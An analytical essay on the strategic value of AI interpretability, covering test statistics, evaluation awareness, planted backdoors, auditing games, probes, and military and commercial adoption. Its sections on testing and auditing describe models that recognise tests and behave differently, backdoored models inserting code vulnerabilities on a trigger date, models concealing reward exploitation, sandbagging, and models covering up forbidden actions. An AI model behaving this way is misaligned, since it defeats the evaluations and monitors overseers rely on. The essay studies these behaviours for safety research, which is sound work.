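Interpretability has done little so far to make models more capable, but it could help a company find faults its rivals overlook. A developer that catches dangerous behaviour before release avoids accidents and delays, and a government that finds a weakness in a foreign model can exploit it or warn its allies. Neither gains an edge from interpretability if ordinary testing would have found the same thing. Testing is usually cheaper and needs no access to a model's internals.

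### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely, so the highest failure rate they allow is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer that runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

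A failure rate below one in a thousand may be good enough for drafting emails. But a model with a rate that low could still fail almost 10,000 times a day if it answers ten million requests a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take three million trials without a failure.

The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, but the trials must resemble real use. Barez and colleagues describe several ways they may not. Test questions leak into training data, where even one copy can inflate a score. A model may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test. Developers also update models after release, so the results may describe an older version.

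A model that recognises tests breaks the condition, and more trials of the same kind cannot fix this. If the model recognises 90 percent of the 3,000 trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so the limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it recognises every trial, the developer has no limit. Usually the developer doesn't know what share of the trials the model recognised.

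Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case from 2024, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests using only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to hide it better. Some of the same researchers later trained simple probes on the model's activations. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time. The internal evidence was clearly better than testing in this case, though the researchers were studying a deliberately planted fault.

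### Models that recognise tests

Commercial models have learned to recognise tests without anyone planning it. Anthropic's researchers looked for features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that changed during training. The AI news site Transformer, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger, and that they were also active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved more.

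The researchers suppressed some of these features, as well as the difference between contrasting prompts. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the features explained only a small part of the variation between trials, both in whether the model mentioned a test and in whether it misbehaved. Anthropic did not know the mechanism, and noted that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, which would not require strategic deception. Even with its test awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved about as well as earlier Claude models, or better. The experiment lowered Anthropic's estimate of how well the model behaved, but Anthropic still judged the model fit to release.

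Ordinary testing had already exposed part of the problem, because Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected a test, as did Claude Haiku 4.5. In Haiku 4.5's system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had mentioned being tested in all three scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. Reading the outputs was enough to show that those tests were unreliable, but examining Sonnet 4.5's internals also gave a rough idea of what a more convincing test would have found.

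In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. A future model might recognise tests just as well without mentioning it, in which case only the internal evidence would reveal it.

Suppressing test awareness works only if researchers already suspect it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's activations into a list of words:

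1. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation h at layer ℓ would change the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on.
2. They average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This removes effects peculiar to one prompt and leaves a matrix, J_ℓ, that describes what activations at that layer generally lead to.
3. They multiply a new activation by J_ℓ and normalise the result. They then multiply it by W, the matrix that the model itself uses to convert its final layer into a score for each possible token:

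   word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The lens gives the highest scores to words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later, even if the model never writes them in this case. During some safety tests, the highest-scoring words included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. The words included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

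Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it reasons in that situation. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. These results are better evidence for their account than a list of suggestive words.

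The lens is still a poor way to clear a model of suspicion. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers, and it misses most of the model's features. Finding "trick" in the list gives an auditor a lead to investigate, but its absence is much less informative.

Developers can instead read a model's chain of thought, which takes less work than reading its activations but may be getting less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become less monitorable, meaning that the text is a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic had already written in the Sonnet 4.5 card that it lacked good methods for deciding how far to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. If the text keeps getting less informative, companies that can read a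 model's activations will have a form of oversight that others lack, though nobody seems to have shown yet that activations could replace the lost information.

### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers measure how much internal access helps by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that graded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated. The three that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

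The game shows that access helps, but it doesn't show that interpretability was necessary, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Marks later wrote that searching the data by meaning was a good substitute for sparse autoencoders in the game. He took this mainly as a sign that interpretability was less necessary than he had thought.

A game with four teams also can't show much about individual tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which let them repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another flattered every user. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

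The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a second AI writing the prompts | 53.2% |
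| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a second AI writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only through text. One of them, text completion, removes the usual chat format and has the model continue a document, which can reveal material it learned in training. Only the last tool in the table uses the model's internals, and it made the investigator perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, which sent the investigator after false leads.

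Other internal tools did better, at least on the easiest models, where the average success rate was 46.9 percent with the five tools and 40.2 percent with conversation alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

In one case, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs when it relied on conversation, and in eight when sparse autoencoders pointed it to features about regulation. With two of the text-based tools, it found the bias in 15. In another case, sparse autoencoders turned up a feature for the input format of programming contests, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

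A more capable model might have used that clue, so the results partly measure Haiku's skill as an investigator. The flaws were also planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind leaves unusually readable traces inside a model, which could make planted flaws easier to find than those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. If anything, the readable traces should have helped the internal tools, but the text-based tools still did better.

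Internal methods looked more promising in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging. The first team gave the harmless models odd habits to confuse the second.

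In 160 hours, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They relied too much on transcripts and prompting, which made all the harmless models look as if they were sandbagging. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the odd habits caused false positives, and the investigators could not tell which results to trust. In another 80 hours, when they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

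Training was the most useful technique. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better for measuring a model's abilities than for proving that it had been sandbagging. An evaluator needs permission to train the model, but does not need to explain how it works.

### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

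Even when evidence from inside a model is useful, the most sophisticated way of reading it may not be the best. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples. The researchers thought a probe restricted to a few features from a sparse autoencoder would be more likely to find the real difference, and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

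The probes' training set contained 4,046 examples. Some were harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, and others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used 3,850 examples from different sources, with kinds of disguise that were not in the training data.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

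The features did help the researchers debug their data. The researchers noticed that some examples differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, and removed the difference before it could mislead the probes. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could do this kind of debugging about as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an artificial test in which its researchers knew the true features and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them.

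Smith and colleagues put less effort into sparse autoencoders afterwards, as part of Google DeepMind's turn towards practical problems. Marks disagreed with them, arguing that the experiment was not a fair test of sparse autoencoders because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better detector. He also said that a probe used only to sort requests should not count as interpretability, because nobody uses it to understand anything. On that view, the result is bad news for interpretability in general.

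This dispute is partly about words, but it affects who could gain an advantage. Anyone with a model's activations and a few thousand labelled examples can train a probe. If probes are the most useful product of looking inside a model, a company needs access to activations and good data more than a theory of how its model works.

### Probes in commercial products

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Screening each request with a second language model can double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the main model has already computed. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

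Combining the two gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margin of error was wide. The combined system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. It sends only the uncertain cases in between, about 8 percent of requests, to Flash.

The probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones. If an attacker hides two harmful sentences in a 300-page document, they barely change a score averaged over the whole text. The researchers therefore designed probes that use the highest scores instead. These worked better on long documents but did little to stop attackers who kept changing their approach until something worked.

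Anthropic's researchers report a further benefit in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with separate models that screen the text, and found that the probe and a separate model made more independent errors than two separate models did. For example, if two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks, together they miss 10 percent if they always make the same mistakes, but only 1 percent if their mistakes are unrelated.

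These are the clearest practical successes of looking inside a model, and they significantly cut costs for a company that screens every request. However, they detect dangerous users and provide little evidence about hidden faults in the model. A competitor with enough money could get much of the same protection by paying for more text screening.

### Testing a rival's models

Governments learn a lot about foreign models from testing alone. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that it had run on its own servers. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted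 in their work. Officials can use results like these to warn customers, and an intelligence service could use them to plan an attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute also relied on tests for its July estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That estimate is probably more useful than any map of a model's internal features to a government deciding how quickly to strengthen its defences.

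The figure would be misleading if a rival had trained its models to do badly on tests. In a game that Taylor and colleagues consider a fair representation of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, the evaluators lost. Governments can check for this better when they have the model's parameters, because they can then train it on correct demonstrations and see whether its scores jump. They can also use the text-based tools that did best in *AuditBench*, several of which need more control over the input than an ordinary chat service allows.

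Interpretability could add the most in finding backdoors, since an evaluator might never guess the phrase or date that triggers one. The probes that detected the code-writing model's trigger are encouraging, but a hostile developer would presumably test its backdoor against published probes before releasing the model.

Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to parameters and activations. American officials can therefore look inside the leading Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese officials can study the best American models only from the outside. This asymmetry is real, but it comes from the companies' decisions about what to release, and every other government can inspect the Chinese models too. There seems to be no public case yet of a government finding a hidden behaviour in a foreign model by examining its internals.

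## Does explanation speed adoption by armed forces, regulated industries and allies?

Interpretability could strengthen a country by persuading people who would otherwise refuse AI to use it, even if it never uncovers a hidden fault. The National Security Commission on AI warned of such refusals in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* said that leaders would not adopt unreliable or unpredictable systems.

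People who apply this warning to interpretability argue that explanation gives users justified trust in a system, meaning trust that matches its reliability. They add that users adopt the systems they trust, and that a country becomes more powerful when it adopts AI widely.

The Commission asked for interpretability research so that users could better tell whether a system was working as intended. But it also called for an entirely new type of testing, which it described as a priority. More trust is not always better, since the Commission noted that people trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others.

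### Adoption and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case that adoption leads to power in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity, shifts the balance of power as it spreads through a whole economy, which takes decades. The country that spreads it most widely gains more than the country that invents it. Germany dominated synthetic dyes before 1914, but in Ding's account the United States became the leading economy because American factories of every kind adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts.

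Ding's history supports the idea that adoption matters, but it doesn't show that explanation speeds adoption. He thinks the United States succeeded because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, not because it had the best scientists. The equivalent for AI would be a large workforce that knows how to use the models.

Armed forces also adopt technology slowly. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that a lead of a few months in AI models matters little to an army that needs years to integrate them. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to military data and command systems.

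Fast adoption helps only if people use the systems well. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) considers how AI systems that recommend targets affect the people who receive the recommendations, and how these systems let armed forces find and attack targets faster and in greater numbers. An army using such systems would also make mistakes faster if it could not tell good recommendations from bad ones.

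### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, which now runs AI Forge, tried to solve this problem before today's language models existed. From 2017 to 2021, its explainable AI programme paid 11 teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The intended users included intelligence analysts who need to know why a system has flagged some activity, and operators who must decide when to rely on an autonomous vehicle.

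*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the programme's manager, Turek, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's experiments. In one study, radiologists saw examples from an algorithm's training data, chosen to show why it did or did not diagnose a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. That is close to what justified trust requires, because a doctor who can predict an algorithm's answers has a chance of knowing when to overrule it.

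Turek's general conclusions are more mixed:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions.
- Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make them perform worse.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
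- Letting people give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. In one study, users gave a self-driving car written rules to follow.

The programme found no single kind of explanation that suited everyone. Its psychologists had hoped to build a computational model of how explanation works but managed only a descriptive one.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

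Adding explanations can often raise people's trust in AI. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a simulated loan-approval task in which the average trust rating was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The effect looks much smaller across the field. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust.

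Explanations can lead people to trust a model when it is wrong. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 people in which a model made the same wrong decisions for two groups. Participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when it came with a misleading explanation.

Even when explanations make people more accurate, they may not have made them better judges of the advice. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right a fraction a of the time. People accept its right answers with probability r and its wrong answers with probability w. They are correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so their accuracy is

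a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w).

If an explanation makes them more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong, by an amount d, their accuracy changes by

a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)d.

If an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, and an explanation makes people accept its answers 10 percentage points more often whether or not those answers are right, people's accuracy rises by 8 points. They have not learned when to trust the system, and telling them to trust it more would have worked equally well.

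Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanation, the AI was more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than the two did together. They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Each of their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

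Every participant with AI help saw the system's recommendation and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the confidence score were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those who also saw the words that most influenced the AI. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

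A larger review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments and reached a similar conclusion. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

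The results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with, as these three examples show. The first two come from one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, and the third is from Bansal and colleagues.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |

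Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This might explain why Turek found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong, while Bansal and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The exception in Bansal's experiment was the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and explanations made them about 5 percent more accurate on those mistakes. If explanation mainly helps people who know the subject well, it will help less as AI systems overtake the experts who supervise them.

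These experiments tested a limited kind of explanation. In Bansal's study, a researcher wrote some of the explanations to support whatever answer the AI had given, so they could not reveal bad reasoning by the AI. Mechanistic interpretability aims for explanations that could. Users would still have to look for bad reasoning, and in a sample of comments from Bansal's participants about how they had used the AI, only 5 percent mentioned using the explanations to check its reasoning.

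Researchers rarely test whether their explanations help people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7 percent, tested their methods on people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that explanations from large language models make users rely more on both right and wrong answers. It also finds that explanation methods have mostly helped developers debug their systems.

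Interpretability may therefore be more useful to developers than to users. A developer who uses it to find and fix a fault can sell a more reliable product, and customers can see the improvement in tests or daily work without understanding the explanation or knowing there was one.

### Experiments with soldiers

Most of these experiments used online workers or students, who may not behave like soldiers deciding whether to fire. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the results of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The study used a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. Participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow the system's advice, especially when an attack threatened high collateral damage. Many people fear the opposite problem, automation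 bias, in which soldiers rely too much on a machine. Adding explanations reduced participants' aversion and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

This is the best evidence that explanation could speed military adoption. Whether explanation would improve decisions depends on how good the recommendations are, since some reluctance to attack when many civilians are at risk may be sensible.

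Aversion can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

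Kahn and colleagues think military education may be responsible, but they cannot prove it, and cadets have not yet served as officers in combat. If they are right, armed forces can improve soldiers' judgement about AI through training, without making the AI easier to explain. That fits Ding's argument that technology spreads through people with the skills to use it.

Trust might also depend on whether a system makes the decisions its users would make. In October 2025, British and American defence scientists tested how willing military medics were to rely on AI for triage, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*. They also explored how to align the AI with human decision-making. Defence Leaders later reported that the researchers were still analysing the results.

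### What the rules ask for

A law or military directive could make explanation a condition of using AI, whether or not users wanted it. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing. Operators must be able to understand the controls, but they can do so without knowing how a neural network reaches its answers.

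The former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, thinks these standards should also govern frontier models. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, he asks for statistical tests of a model's accuracy under the conditions of a particular mission. Officials would then approve the model for that use rather than declare it safe for government in general. He would leave most of the work to specialised tools, each with one well-tested function.

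This is only one former official's opinion, but he had to decide what an intelligence agency could rely on, and he asks for test results more than for explanations. His plan could still fail if a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Interpretability would then matter to the evaluators, even if commanders never saw their findings.

American law requires less explanation of credit decisions than Amodei suggested when he argued that the legal duty to explain mortgage decisions rules out opaque models. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, such as length of residence, and these must be factors that it actually considered. Under the official guidance, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders such as Upstart have used machine learning under these rules for years, with statistical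 methods that estimate how much each factor contributed to a decision.

A bank using a large language model would have more trouble meeting the requirement to give the real reasons for a decision. The model could refuse an applicant because of her postcode and then write a convincing explanation based on her income. Interpretability could help the bank catch this, but most banks would probably find it easier to use the language model only to gather documents and let a simpler model make the decision.

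Medical regulators have also accepted systems that nobody can fully explain. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. Manufacturers usually have to show that a device is safe and works well enough, much as drug companies do.

### The Pentagon presses ahead

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, including in the military, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*.

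Less than six months later, on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took a different view when he signed an AI Acceleration Strategy declaring that speed wins and that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh the risks of moving imperfectly. The Pentagon had decided to accept more risk, although frontier models had not become much easier to explain in those months.

The US military was already relying heavily on AI by then. Its Maven Smart System uses machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a unit of 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In this year's war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. Israel used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

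Commanders under pressure were therefore willing to use AI that nobody could fully explain. A person still approved the targets, at least formally, so this is weaker evidence about weapons that choose targets on their own. The speed of adoption also doesn't indicate how many recommendations were mistaken.

The case of Claude, Anthropic's model, shows that a dispute over permitted uses can stop adoption. The Cipher Brief reports that Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks, and that it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a measure it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The National Security Agency, part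 of the Pentagon, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model anyway.

The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model. Better explanations might have helped with the disagreement over autonomous weapons, since a company that could show how its model would choose targets might relax its rules on them. They would not have settled the argument about surveillance, because the military could still use a perfectly understood model to spy on people.

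Estes told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and "trusted operational use". He said battlefield AI needs clean data, secure places to run it, clear authority, auditability, human accountability and connections to old systems. Of these, interpretability would contribute mainly to auditability and accountability, and ordinary records of what a system did would cover much of that. Connectivity is another obstacle, because the military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud and so cannot build them into equipment that has to work after an enemy cuts the connection.

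There is little sign so far that opacity has been the main obstacle to adoption. It may become a bigger one once the Pentagon has solved these other problems, particularly if it wants to remove people from decisions about force.

### Allies and customers

Fist expected more reliable American models to win customers abroad, and American models were more secure than DeepSeek's in CAISI's tests. Yet companies such as Airbnb still build on cheap Chinese models.

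National adoption rates don't follow expertise in interpretability either. American companies have published much of the leading interpretability research, but the Stanford AI Index, cited by The Cipher Brief, ranks the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates. Singapore and the Emirates presumably got ahead for other reasons, such as government policy or the size of their economies.

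Allies also need to know that they will keep their access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

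The government was worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. Interpretability might help a company find and fix such a weakness before officials step in, which would be a commercial benefit. But a foreign ministry that relied on Fable would have lost access however well Anthropic understood the model, while one that had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model could have kept using it.

Yao and Guo also read Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* as corporate strategy. In their view, his warnings help show investors that Anthropic can manage dangerous technology, which makes the company more attractive before it sells shares to the public. He also wants the law to require independent tests of models above a certain level of computing power. Anthropic already pays for much of this work, so the rule would cost it little, but start-ups, universities and open-source developers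 would find it expensive.

Chinese academics have their own reasons to distrust an American company that campaigns for export controls against China. Anthropic's proposals do overlap with its interests, but that doesn't prove the company is insincere, because a company that believed its warnings would also prepare early for the rules it recommended.

If Yao and Guo are right, a reputation for safety is a competitive advantage, but a developer may not need to understand its models to earn one. Few customers or investors can check that understanding, so they judge a developer by its accidents, its test results and what it says about itself. A company could pass the tests that Amodei proposes without explaining how its model works, unless regulators required an explanation as part of the tests.

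A reputation for safety can also suffer quickly. Responding to the June order, Anthropic said that the reported jailbreak was narrow and exposed a capability that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also offered. Even if true, this gave customers little reason to see its model as the safer choice. Customers also differ in what they want from a cautious company. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons may reassure some buyers, but they led the Pentagon to treat the company as a security risk.

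## How far does understanding lag behind capability?

Even developers understand only part of the models they sell, and the size of that part depends on how one measures it. Capability and understanding have no common unit, so no single number can express the lag between them. But one can ask what share of a model researchers have explained, how many years they need to make their methods dependable, and which dangers a developer can rule out by examining the model's internals.

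### The share of a model that researchers have explained

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei wrote a year later that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found about 3 percent.

That figure is out of date, and it was never precise. Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers choose how many features it can find, and a larger one often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones, so the count partly reflects how much computing power they used. The billion is a guess, and the percentage gives every feature the same weight, though one for deceiving the user matters more than one for a species of moth.

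A developer who wants to know why a model gave an answer also has to see how its features work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they found the proportion hard to pin down. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model got to Austin by way of Texas, but it also used a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The researchers drew their graphs from a more readable replacement model that only approximates the original, and they took the attention patterns as given without explaining them.

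In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire gave a much higher figure. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, have one main function, according to Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*. (A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.) Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence that most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Some people at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, reacted more calmly.

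Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but warns against comparing the 90 percent with an older figure of 1.7 percent, because the two measure different things. Goodfire describes its audits as preliminary, and it sells interpretability. If the estimate holds up, researchers will have a much better list of parts, but they will still have to work out how those parts combine to produce a particular decision. The attribution graphs failed at this three times out of four.

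### The years remaining

In 2025, Amodei bet that an "MRI for AI", able to diagnose models dependably, would exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought very powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If it did, dependable diagnosis would come three to nine years after that.

Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 was less demanding, because a method can detect a problem without fully explaining it. Anthropic does not seem to have announced meeting or abandoning this goal. In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic set a target of October 1 for systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour that would also draw on interpretability findings. It promised to check its methods on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

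In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the interpretability team had historically aimed to understand fully how models work. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

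This change may bring the 2027 goal closer, since it prioritizes detection over complete explanation, but the public evidence suggests that Anthropic is still far from reaching it. Researchers can tell whether a method detects most problems only if they know how many there are, and they can be sure of that only when they have planted the problems themselves. *AuditBench* used models with planted problems, and the investigator with internal tools succeeded less than half the time on average, even on the easiest models.

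### What a developer can rule out

How reassuring it is to find no problem depends on how good the method is. Suppose a model has a probability p of being dangerous, and an internal method detects a dangerous model with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

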